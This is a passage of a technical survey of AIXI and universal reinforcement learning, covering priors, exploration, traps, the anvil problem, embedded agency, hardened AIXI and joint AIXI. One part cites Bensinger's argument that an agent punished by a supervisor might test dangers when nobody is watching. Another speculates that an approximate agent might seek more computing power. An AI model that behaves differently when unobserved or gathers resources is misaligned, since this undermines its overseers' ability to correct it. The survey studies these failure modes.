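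Solomonoff's predictor does not have this weakness. Switching to a different universal machine changes its number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter's results rule out any such guarantee for AIXI. Requiring each machine to be able to imitate some standard machine with a few extra bits would not exclude the bad ones, since a dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon=0.1$ needs only four. Requiring the standard machine to imitate the candidate with a few extra bits as well would not exclude dogmatic machines whose habit is simple. Somebody would also still have to choose the standard machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how likely they are to simulate one another, but the stable distribution he was looking for does not exist.

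A designer can avoid the problem by narrowing the class of hypotheses. If a Bayes-optimal agent considers only finite-state worlds in which it can always get back to any state, and looks further ahead as it ages, it learns to act optimally, whatever weights it gives those worlds. But this assumes that no mistake is permanent, and Hutter designed AIXI to do without that assumption.

### Guarantees that exclude nothing

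*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Suppose policy B does at least as well as policy A in every computable environment and better in at least one. Then the two must act differently after some history. Consider an environment that replays this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one A would take, and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable even if A is not, because it only has to store one finite history and one action. A does better than B there, which contradicts the assumption. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including one that repeats a single action forever and one that tries to minimise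 its reward.

AIXI's top score on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence is a weak guarantee for a different reason. The score depends on the universal prior, which is set by the choice of universal machine. If a dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a bad enough policy, its score on the ordinary measure can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

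### Optimality in the long run

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best possible policy in the true environment, so the standard does not depend on a prior. Let $V^*_\mu$ be the best value available in the true environment $\mu$ after the history so far, and let the gap be $V^*_\mu-V^\pi_\mu$. The standard has three main versions, and under each, an agent must meet the standard in every environment of the class.

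| Asymptotic optimality | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strong | The gap tends to 0 with probability 1 |
| In mean | The expected gap tends to 0 |
| Weak | The average gap over all steps so far tends to 0 with probability 1 |

Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose one lever always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and an agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 10 mistakes in its first 1,000 steps, and its average gap tends to 0, so it meets the weak standard in this environment. It fails the strong standard and the standard in mean because it is certain to make each of these mistakes, and they never end.

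To be asymptotically optimal, an agent has to explore infinitely often and for long enough each time. A reward may come only after a long run of unrewarding actions, and it may become available only late in the agent's life. Each exploration therefore has to cover the agent's effective horizon, the number of steps that contain nearly all of the remaining discount weight. If each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the next 44 steps contain all but 1 percent of that weight.

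This requirement conflicts with the strong standard. An agent that keeps making long explorations has a large gap at the start of each one, but an agent that stops exploring can miss a change in the environment. Lattimore and Hutter used this conflict to prove that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments with a computable discount function. Leike later stressed that the theorem covers only deterministic policies.

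For some discount functions, such policies cannot meet even the weak standard. For example, if the weight of step $k$ is $1/(k(k+1))$, the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. Exploration that starts at step 1,000 may then have to last another 1,000 steps, which is too large a share of the agent's life for the average to recover.

### Agents that keep exploring

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for a much simpler problem, explores by acting on hypotheses that may be wrong. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. The theorem assumes that the true environment belongs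 to a countable class of hypotheses, each with positive weight. It does not assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

The proof is easiest to follow when the environments are deterministic. If the agent draws an environment that is too optimistic, it will receive lower rewards than predicted and discard that hypothesis. It may not discard a hypothesis that is too pessimistic when acting on it, since the policy that is best under that hypothesis may never lead to the better rewards. But the true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent always has a chance of drawing it, or one with an equally good policy. The high rewards that follow will refute the pessimistic hypothesis.

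Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent commits to each draw for a whole horizon. Leike and colleagues describe an environment in which the agent earns 1/2 per step unless it explores, and can never rule out that two exploratory actions in a row would lead to higher rewards. Once it takes the first, it is committed to the second, even though turning back would be best. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's expected value falls at least 0.045 short of the optimum infinitely often.

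Exploration of this kind can also be wasteful. Suppose the first of 101 levers gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the remaining 99 give nothing. Over 100 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever each time and loses a total of 1 compared with the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, adds a separate exploration phase to AIXI. The agent calculates how much it could expect to learn over the next effective horizon about which environment it is in. If this exceeds a threshold, it spends that horizon learning as much as possible and ignores reward. Otherwise it acts like AIXI for one step. The threshold falls towards zero over time. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age. It explores more thoroughly than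 Thompson sampling because it also learns the value of actions that no promising hypothesis recommends.

In 2016, researchers did not know whether any randomised agent could meet the strong standard in all computable environments. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter answered this in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) with an agent called Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments if its horizon is bounded, as it is with ordinary geometric discounting.

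Randomness helps because the value of a policy averages over choices the agent has not yet made. If an agent decides afresh at each step whether to keep exploring, and the probability that it does is small, its expected loss is small at every step, even in the middle of an exploration. If the probability shrinks slowly enough, explorations of any given length still happen infinitely often.

### The danger of trying everything

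A trap is a situation that an agent cannot escape and in which its actions no longer affect its reward. Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, because once it is in one, no policy can earn more than its own, so it counts as optimal. To be asymptotically optimal, an agent even has to explore possible traps, because any of them might contain a large reward.

If the agent with the 0.5 habit used Thompson sampling, it would draw the optimistic hypothesis with probability 0.4 each time, and would then try the new action. If that hypothesis is true, the agent soon finds the reward that AIXI would have missed forever. If the pessimistic hypothesis is true, the agent has a more than 99 percent chance of trying the action within ten draws, and its reward is then 0 forever. The optimality theorem holds in both cases.

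*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states informally that, in a world with traps, an agent either falls into one or is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter later proved a formal version, in which an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments will, with probability 1, eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated. Incapacitated here means, roughly, that the agent could no longer cause its own destruction even if it tried. The theorem assumes that the agent's prospects in the true environment do not approach the maximum possible reward. An agent that already expected nearly the maximum would have little to gain from trying anything else.

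Given this theorem, Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too high. Giving up asymptotic optimality and returning to Bayes-optimality would not ensure sensible caution, because a Bayes-optimal agent's caution is only as good as its prior, and the dogmatic prior makes an agent fear harmless actions. They propose an agent that defers to a mentor instead of exploring on its own.

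Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the dilemma by assuming that agents can recover from their mistakes. Without this assumption, no agent can keep its regret low in every environment, where regret is the total expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. If one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to 0 forever, an agent that does not know which is which will lose 1 per step in one of the two possible worlds. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if the loss from having acted badly up to step $t$ tends to zero for an agent that then switches to the best policy. They show that in such environments, with a suitable discount function, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has an average regret per step that tends to zero.

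### AIQI: predicting returns instead of environments

All the agents above use models of the environment. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free and directly estimates how much reward will follow each action. In February 2026, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee proved in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that a model-free agent can come arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour in general environments. They call the agent AIQI, for Universal AI with Q-Induction, after the Q-values that represent the value of actions in reinforcement learning.

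AIQI predicts its return, which is the discounted sum of its next $H$ rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It rounds each return down to a multiple of $1/M$, so with $M=100$ a return of 0.537 becomes 0.53. Its mixture consists of return-predictors, which give a probability for each rounded return after any history and action. At each step, AIQI calculates each action's expected return under this mixture and takes the action with the highest. With a small probability $\tau$, it picks an action at random instead.

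A return that covers the next 66 rewards is not known until 66 steps have passed, so the agent cannot record a return for every step and use them all for its next prediction. AIQI therefore inserts a return into its record only once every $N$ steps. It uses $N$ separate mixtures with staggered schedules, so that one of them is ready to make a prediction at each step.

The theorem concerns a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. With probability 1, AIQI's gap eventually stays within $\varepsilon$, or exceeds it by an amount that shrinks to zero, if

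$$\tau\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\qquad M\ge\frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},\qquad \gamma^H\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\qquad N\ge H+\log_\gamma\frac{\varepsilon}{5}$$

For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, AIQI may pick a random action at most once in 1,000 steps on average. It also needs at least 1,000 possible returns, a horizon of 66 steps and a period of at least 104 steps.

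The theorem's remaining condition, that each mixture contain the true return-predictor, is harder to meet. The true returns depend on how AIQI itself will act, which depends in turn on its mixtures, so the hypotheses have to include a correct description of the agent that uses them. This is a form of the grain of truth problem. Kim and Lee can satisfy the condition with a reflective oracle, an idealised randomising device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

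Under these conditions, the mixtures learn to predict the returns of AIQI's own policy. Random actions make the predictions accurate for short sequences of actions that AIQI would not normally choose, too. AIQI therefore eventually takes nearly the best action at each step, given how it will act later. Kim and Lee show that the small shortfalls at each step add up to at most $\varepsilon$, because discounting gives the distant future little weight.

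AIQI cannot learn from another agent's behaviour as well as AIXI can. If some policy could learn to act optimally from a history that another agent produced, AIXI can too. AIQI may fail because it learns how much reward followed when the other agent was in control, which may differ from the reward AIQI would get if it acted well itself.

AIQI's constant rate of exploration also makes traps a serious danger. Suppose that one of two actions is always fatal and AIQI picks an action at random once every 1,000 steps on average. It then has about a 99 percent chance of taking the fatal action within 10,000 steps, even if it never chooses that action deliberately.

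## Can AIXI understand damage to its own hardware?

An accident could crush the computer that runs AIXI in a robot, or change what that computer does, but AIXI has no hypothesis that describes such an accident correctly. Each environment in Hutter's mixture takes the agent's actions as inputs and gives probabilities for percepts. An environment can include a computer being smashed on camera and make every later reward zero. But it cannot give a probability to the agent's next action, so it cannot represent a world that computes that action or replaces it with another. AIXI also plans as if it will select every future action by the same rule, whatever happens in between. Furthermore, a world that ran AIXI would be as uncomputable as AIXI itself, which alone excludes it from the mixture.

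### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the resulting danger the anvil problem. Suppose AIXI controls a robot and designs its own experiments. AIXI has never seen what happens when an anvil lands on its processor, so it may drop one there to find out. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the argument as a dialogue between Bensinger and an invented defender of AIXI, who proposes a series of repairs.

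The defender first proposes giving AIXI more data, for example from a scanner that reports the state of each transistor in its computer. Bensinger replies that AIXI could predict the scanner's output perfectly and still assume that it will choose all its future actions with its memory intact.

Another proposal is to train AIXI to avoid danger. A supervisor could lower the reward whenever the robot lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff, and AIXI, which generalises well, would soon avoid similar dangers. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger objects that this teaches AIXI what the supervisor considers dangerous, which may differ from what is dangerous. AIXI might also notice that it is punished only when a hand is near the reward button, and test the cliff when nobody is watching. Some dangers also come without warning, so the supervisor would have no chance to lower the reward beforehand.

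The defender also suggests adding programs that halt, so that AIXI can predict the end of its experience. Bensinger answers that simpler programs without a halt will fit the same past observations. If the rule "everything stops when the anvil lands" takes 20 extra bits, a program with that rule has about a millionth of the weight of the same program without it, and nothing AIXI observes before the anvil lands will change that ratio.

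This last objection is not convincing. Hutter's mixture already contains programs that stop producing percepts, and the corrected choice rule counts no reward after the stop. A program that models the camera and its power supply needs no special rule about anvils, because the physics that explains the camera's normal output also predicts that a crushed camera sends nothing. A reader of Bensinger's essay imagined an AIXI that controls machines in several cities. Whenever one breaks, AIXI can no longer see or act in that city, so it has evidence about what losing the last machine would mean.

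Another reader pointed out that small children would die from similar mistakes if their parents did not watch them. Bensinger agreed and accepted that his criticism would be wrong if AIXI began without a concept of death but eventually acquired one. So the dispute depends on what AIXI can learn from experiences that do not kill it.

### Dualistic and embedded agents

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) traces the fault to the problem that AIXI solves. His example, the Heating Up game, is the box that destroys its prizes if the agent's hardware gets too hot. He argues that no combination of an agent and an environment in Hutter's framework can represent this game.

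Hutter's framework treats an agent as a function from histories to actions. Suppose two robots both enter the code that opens the box. One had the code in its memory, and the other found it by running its processor at full power. Both robots are the same function, so any environment in the framework must reward them equally. But in the game, the first robot gets ten prizes and the second gets none.

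Limiting AIXI's computing power does not solve this. Soares considers a predictor that runs every program up to some length for at most $t$ steps per turn. The predictor needs more than $t$ steps per turn, and so does simulating any world that contains it. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to every world in which it exists.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the general difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than her world, is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and can reason about and improve herself. The paper calls agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded,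 and it uses AIXI as its formal model of Alexei.

Alexei can choose the best action by comparing the results of different inputs to the game. Emmy's choice is part of her world, and only one choice will actually happen, so it is unclear what the results of the others would mean. Soares raises the same difficulty about a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. A complete theory of embedded agents would have to resolve this difficulty, but an agent may be able to protect its hardware without such a theory.

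### Souls and pain

Hutter has long maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil on itself. Many people throughout history have believed in a soul separate from the body and still taken care of their bodies, so a false theory of the mind need not lead to reckless behaviour.

Critics answer that people also feel pain. Pain usually begins before an injury becomes fatal, and it protects people even if they have no theory of how the body produces thought. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly, and some die as a result. Human survival is therefore weak evidence that a dualistic reasoner would be safe without pain.

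Engineers could, however, give AIXI something similar. Sensors in the robot could lower its reward when something presses on the casing, and AIXI would learn to avoid pressure long before it learned what was inside. This automates the supervisor's punishment and removes the problem of the hand near the button, but it protects the robot only from dangers the sensors can detect in time.

People also have evidence from brain surgery. When surgeons stimulate a patient's brain with electrodes, the patient's behaviour changes, which shows that the brain produces behaviour. Hutter and Wyeth disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could learn the same lesson from a similar experiment. They eventually found they had been using different definitions of AIXI.

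### A robot in a radioactive room

Wyeth considers the Heating Up game a poor test and prefers a case in which the hardware produces decisions the agent did not intend. In a version Samuel Alexander suggested, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer. Wyeth argues that AIXI would keep returning to such a room, each time planning to behave properly.

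Wyeth models the damage with an action-corruption function $f$. The expression $f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}a_t,e_{<t})$ is the probability that the robot carries out action $a'_t$ when its policy selects $a_t$, given everything it has done and perceived before. The prime marks an action the robot actually carried out.

In a small example, the robot can do one of three things in each cycle: work in a shielded room for a reward of 0.55, clean the radioactive room for a reward of 1, or spill waste there for a reward of 0. No sensible policy would select the spill, but when the robot selects cleaning, radiation makes it spill waste instead half the time. Its first six cycles might go as follows.

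| Cycle | Action selected | Action carried out | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | Clean | 1 |
| 2 | Clean | Clean | 1 |
| 3 | Clean | Spill | 0 |
| 4 | Clean | Clean | 1 |
| 5 | Clean | Spill | 0 |
| 6 | Clean | Spill | 0 |

From cycle 4 onwards, the history contains an action that AIXI would never have chosen. AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value from the start, which does not determine what it should do after such a history. This definition can be extended in two natural ways.

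One option is to keep the actions that the robot carried out and choose the best next action from there. AIXI then behaves like an expert who takes over the controller from a friend who has played badly. The expert doesn't treat the friend's mistakes as evidence about the rules of the game. In the robot's record, every cleaning action earned 1 and every spill earned 0, so AIXI selects cleaning again. It expects a reward of 1 per cycle but gets 0.5 on average, and more experience will never correct the error.

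The other extension ignores the recorded actions. The agent keeps its percepts and recalculates, from the first cycle onwards, the action that it would have selected:

$$a^*_t=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

It then plans as if it had taken these actions. Wyeth developed this version with Hutter and now calls it hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. In the robot's recalculated history, it cleaned six times and earned a reward of 1 only three times. If it estimates the reward for cleaning by the average so far, it now expects 0.5 and moves to the shielded room. The recalculation correctly gives "clean" for all six cycles because the average was at least 0.6 in cycles two through six.

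The recalculation slows approximation of the agent by a factor of roughly the number of cycles so far, but it does not raise a near-optimal version's level of uncomputability.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let $\mu$ be the true environment without radiation. Its corrupted version $\mu_f$ treats the radiation as part of the world, so it takes the selected actions as inputs and averages over the actions that the robot might carry out instead:

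$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\parallel a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a_i,e_{<i})$$

In the example, cleaning always pays 1 in $\mu$, but in $\mu_f$ it pays 1 only half the time. The theorem is that hardened AIXI, acting in $\mu$ while $f$ corrupts its actions, receives any given sequence of percepts with exactly the same probability as ordinary AIXI would in $\mu_f$. Rewards are part of percepts, so the two agents also have the same value:

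$$V^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu}=V^{\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the policy of hardened AIXI, and $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the behaviour that results when $f$ corrupts it.

The proof requires a fixed rule for breaking ties, so that the percepts determine every selected action. For any sequence of percepts with selected actions $a^*$, the probability that the robot carries out actions $a'$ and receives those percepts is $\mu$'s probability for the percepts given $a'$, multiplied by the probabilities with which $f$ turns each $a^*_i$ into $a'_i$. Summing over all possible $a'$ gives the formula for $\mu_f$ with $a^*$ as its input, which is the probability that ordinary AIXI would receive those percepts in $\mu_f$.

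Corruption is therefore part of the environment. If the radiation always swapped left and right, hardened AIXI could learn to select left in order to go right. If $f$ is computable and $\mu$ is in Hutter's class of environments, $\mu_f$ is also in the class, so AIXI's usual guarantee of correct prediction applies.

This suggests a way to prevent the anvil accident. Before giving the robot powerful arms, engineers could interfere with its computer in harmless ways while it watches its movements. Hardened AIXI would learn that physical changes inside the box alter the effects of its selections. The shortest programs would explain this with the same physics they use for the rest of the world, and would predict that a falling anvil alters those effects permanently. The agent would avoid the anvil even though none of its hypotheses describes the box as the source of its selections. This argument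 is informal and goes beyond the theorem, but if it holds, it counts against Bensinger's criticism by his own test.

Hardened AIXI has a reason to believe that its selections affect what the robot does, rather than conclude that physics alone determines it. It can calculate its own selections exactly, whereas predicting them from the physics of its computer would be extremely difficult. Hypotheses in which its selections matter should therefore predict better when nothing interferes with the hardware.

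The theorem guarantees hardened AIXI only the reward that AIXI would earn in $\mu_f$, which can be low if AIXI stops exploring too early or has a dogmatic prior. An agent that has never experienced harmless interference might still drop an anvil on its own hardware.

The function $f$ also changes only actions. The definition assumes that the robot has a correct record of its percepts and recalculates its past selections without error. Real radiation could flip bits in the memory that stores the percepts or in the processor that does the recalculation, and the theorem covers neither case.

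A real robot would also only approximate AIXI. If it recalculated its past actions on a faster processor, it might find better ones and treat its old mistakes as corruption. It might then conclude that more computing power prevents corruption and try to get more. Nobody has proved whether it would behave this way. Self-reflective AIXI, a later agent that predicts its own actions, can learn about many kinds of corruption without recalculating its past.

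### Agents that the world computes

Hardened AIXI is still a dualistic agent, because its selections come from outside the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this separation between agent and world in two stages.

In the first stage, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment, but an outside machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code. At each step the current program proposes its successor, and the environment returns the program that will run next. This may be the proposed program, an edited version of it, or a useless string of bits. Such an agent can in principle predict changes to its own code. Orseau and Ring point out that neither AIXI nor AIXItl can do this.

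Even at this first stage, no agent can be optimal in the sense of doing as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that reads its code and gives it a reward of 0 forever, but gives every other agent a reward of 1. In Hutter's setting, by contrast, an environment receives only actions, so it cannot treat two agents differently while they act alike.

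In the second stage the environment also runs the agent's code. The agent is then just some of the bits in the world, and $\pi_t$ stands for those bits at step $t$. Orseau and Ring define the best agent as the initial program with the highest value:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

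The set $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains the programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits, the longest the programmers are willing to write. Without this limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long. The distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state of the bits, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the discount weight.

This definition takes a maximum only once, at the start, whereas AIXI's choice rule takes one at every cycle. The programmers choose the initial program, and the world's own dynamics determine everything after that. The definition needs no separate limit on computing time because the agent gets only as much computation as the world provides.

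Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent begins as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. Suppose the heart has a 90 percent chance of surviving each step in one initial square and a 50 percent chance in another. Over three equally weighted steps, the heart survives for an expected 2.44 steps or so in the first square and 0.88 in the second. The better square may have to detect and dodge the moving patterns, but the definition does not require it to contain any representation of itself or its goal.

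The anvil needs no special treatment in this framework. If the utility depends on the agent's survival, an initial program that leads the robot to crush itself has a low value. But the programmers have to compare the programs, and they can do so only if they know $\rho$. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into it. Soares objects that $\rho$ must already contain our beliefs about the world, so the definition explains little about how an embedded agent should form beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. The criticism is fair, since the equation defines the designer's goal without narrowing down what kind of program to write.

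Some researchers have tried to add more structure. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents in this framework that treat their future selves as ordinary parts of the world. In one model based on formal logic, a naive agent of this kind can, through its own reasoning, keep putting off an important task forever.

### An agent smaller than its world

The big world hypothesis in machine learning is that the world is always too large for an agent to learn completely, so the agent should never stop adapting. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives this limit from embeddedness. Its environments can simulate any algorithm and follow the same local rule everywhere, so what happens in a finite region depends only on that region and its surroundings. The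 Game of Life is one such environment, and its local rule sets each cell's next state from the current states of that cell and its eight neighbours.

An agent in this model is a finite automaton, a simple machine with inputs, outputs and an internal state. The environment simulates the agent in part of its space. The size of the agent's internal state limits its memory and computing capacity, but the environment has no such limit. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the agent's inputs include everything around its internal state that can affect that state over some number of steps, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learner that sees only part of its world.

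This brings back the familiar picture of an agent and an environment that exchange signals, but the picture now follows from the physics. Damage now counts as an input, because anything that reaches the automaton's internal state has to cross its boundary. A falling anvil, for example, is an input that leaves the automaton in a state from which it may never act sensibly again. The model does not explain how an agent could foresee such damage.

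Lewandowski and colleagues are more interested in continual learning, and propose a goal that they call interactivity. Let $b$ be the agent's behaviour, meaning its sequence of inputs and outputs, and let $\mathbb{K}$ be the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. Interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{I}_T=\mathbb{K}(b_{t:t+T-1})-\mathbb{K}(b_{t:t+T-1}\mid b_{0:t-1})$$

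The second term is the length of the shortest program that can also use the agent's past. A thousand zeros score close to 0 because they are simple with or without the past. A thousand new coin flips also score close to 0, because the past does not help predict them. A high score requires future behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past. The agent's capacity limits how high it can score.

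Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting, though they call this thesis speculative. A machine that endlessly replays a random 1,000-bit recording is a counterexample to a strict reading of the thesis, because it scores about 1,000 over each repetition but learns nothing. Their theorem that an agent must keep learning to be optimal applies to a second version of the measure, which replaces program length with the agent's own prediction errors. That version compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a copy that has stopped, so the score is zero if learning stops.

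They tested this version on neural networks that observed only their own actions. Deep linear networks could sustain interactivity, but networks with a standard nonlinear component, the ReLU, could not. Adding layers to the linear networks raised their scores much more than widening the layers did. These agents had no outside world to learn about and no hardware to protect, so the experiment tests continual learning and provides no evidence about whether an agent can learn to avoid an anvil.

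## What if one prior covers both actions and percepts?

Since AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as given, the most direct fix is to let each hypothesis describe the whole history, including actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that they meant it as an illustration of how a universal agent can fail when it models itself, not as a good design.

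### From histories back to percepts

Joint AIXI's prior is Solomonoff's universal distribution $M$ over the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, with actions treated as data just like percepts. Each hypothesis is a program that outputs both. Such a program might describe a laboratory, the robot in it and the circuits that move the robot's arm.

To choose an action, the agent still needs the probability of each percept given each action it could take. Joint AIXI gets this by ordinary conditioning. If $h$ is the history before cycle $t$, its prediction is

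$$\xi_{\text{joint}}(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{M(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{M(h\,a_t)}$$

It then plans as AIXI does, with these predictions in place of those of the universal environment mixture $\xi$. The ratio is a weighted average of the hypotheses' own predictions, in which hypothesis $\nu$ has the weight

$$\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(h\,a_t)}{M(h\,a_t)}$$

Because $a_t$ appears in the numerator, a hypothesis gains weight if it gave that action a high probability, whereas in AIXI's mixture only percepts can change the weights.

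Suppose an agent has one pull remaining and two equally likely hypotheses. Under both, the left lever gives a reward of 0.3. Under hypothesis A, the right lever gives 0 and the agent pulls it with probability 0.9. Under hypothesis B, the right lever gives 1 and the agent pulls it with probability 0.1. AIXI ignores the predictions about its own behaviour, expects 0.5 from the right lever and pulls it. Joint AIXI multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of pulling the right lever under that hypothesis, which gives 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B after rescaling. It therefore expects 0.1 from the right lever and pulls the left one.

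### Actions as evidence

The two agents follow different decision theories. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe the difference with a hidden state $s$ that may influence both the agent's action and what it then perceives. Evidential decision theory uses the action as evidence about $s$:

$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$$

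Causal decision theory treats the action as an intervention, as if someone had reached in from outside and set it. The action then reveals nothing about its usual causes, so the belief about $s$ stays as it was:

$$P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box or take both it and a second box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time and the agent initially thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty. By the evidential formula, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. By the causal formula, the values are $500,000 and $501,000. The evidential agent therefore takes one box and usually ends up much richer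 than the causal agent, which takes both.

The evidential agent does worse if a parasite makes people fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but the agent refuses because petting would be evidence that it is already infected. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer for agents that are part of their world.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two evidential agents. One treats only its past actions and the action it is considering as evidence, while the other also includes everything it plans to do later. Joint AIXI is the first kind, which Wyeth and Hutter consider somewhat short-sighted. AIXI does not treat even its past actions as evidence about the hidden state, whereas the causal agent of Everitt and colleagues does.

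Evidential conditioning can also mislead an agent about actions it has already taken. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes this problem in sequence models, such as language models, when they choose actions by predicting them. For example, a model might be trained on records of experts who knew which lever paid. If the model happens to pull the right-hand lever, it may infer that an expert pulled that lever and that the lever therefore pays. The remedy is to treat each action as an intervention once the model has produced it. If no hidden factor influences both actions and observations, conditioning on actions does no harm.

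*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends the evidential view for worlds that contain similar agents. If two AI systems are copies of one model, what one does is evidence about what the other will do. On this view, an agent that ignores such evidence discards information about its world.

### An environment that copies the action

Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI's predictor on what may be the simplest environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward is the number it chose. AIXI's mixture contains this environment with weight $w$, so it gives the correct rewards a total probability of at least $w$, whatever the agent does.

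For joint AIXI, a history in this environment is a string such as 00111100, in which each even bit (a percept) repeats the odd bit before it (an action). If a computable rule generates the actions, the whole string is computable and $M$ learns it quickly. But if the actions follow no computable rule, $M$ may not learn the repetition. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) shows that for some such strings, the probability $M$ assigns to the repeated bit does not converge to 1.

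The proof uses semimeasure loss. It first constructs a string $z$ after which the sequence probably stops under $M$. For a given number $n$, a computer starts with $z$ empty and approximates $M$ from below. Whenever it finds that adding one of the two possible next bits to $z$ gives a string with probability above $2^{-n}$, it appends the other bit. Each step discards at least $2^{-n}$ of probability, so there can be at most $2^n$ steps. After the last step, neither continuation of $z$ has probability above $2^{-n}$.

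Yet $z$ is fairly probable. A program with only $n$ built in can run this procedure and print $z$ bit by bit, then search forever for another continuation to avoid. Up to a constant factor, the probability of $z$ is therefore at least $1/n^2$. For $n=20$, ignoring the constant, this is 1/400, while the two continuations together have probability at most about 1/500,000. So $M$ assigns a probability of less than 1/1,000 to another bit following $z$.

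Lattimore and colleagues join such strings for larger and larger $n$, then write every bit twice. A program that stopped producing output after $z$ now has a counterpart that stops halfway through a pair. So $M$ infinitely often gives at least some fixed share of its probability to the sequence ending just before the repeated bit.

The total probability of the correct rewards is the product of the probabilities at each step. If the share lost each time were 10 percent, this product would fall below 0.00003 after 100 losses. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that, for some action sequence, the total probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives the correct rewards tends to 0. The probability that AIXI's mixture gives them never falls below $w$, so joint AIXI's predictor does not dominate AIXI's mixture.

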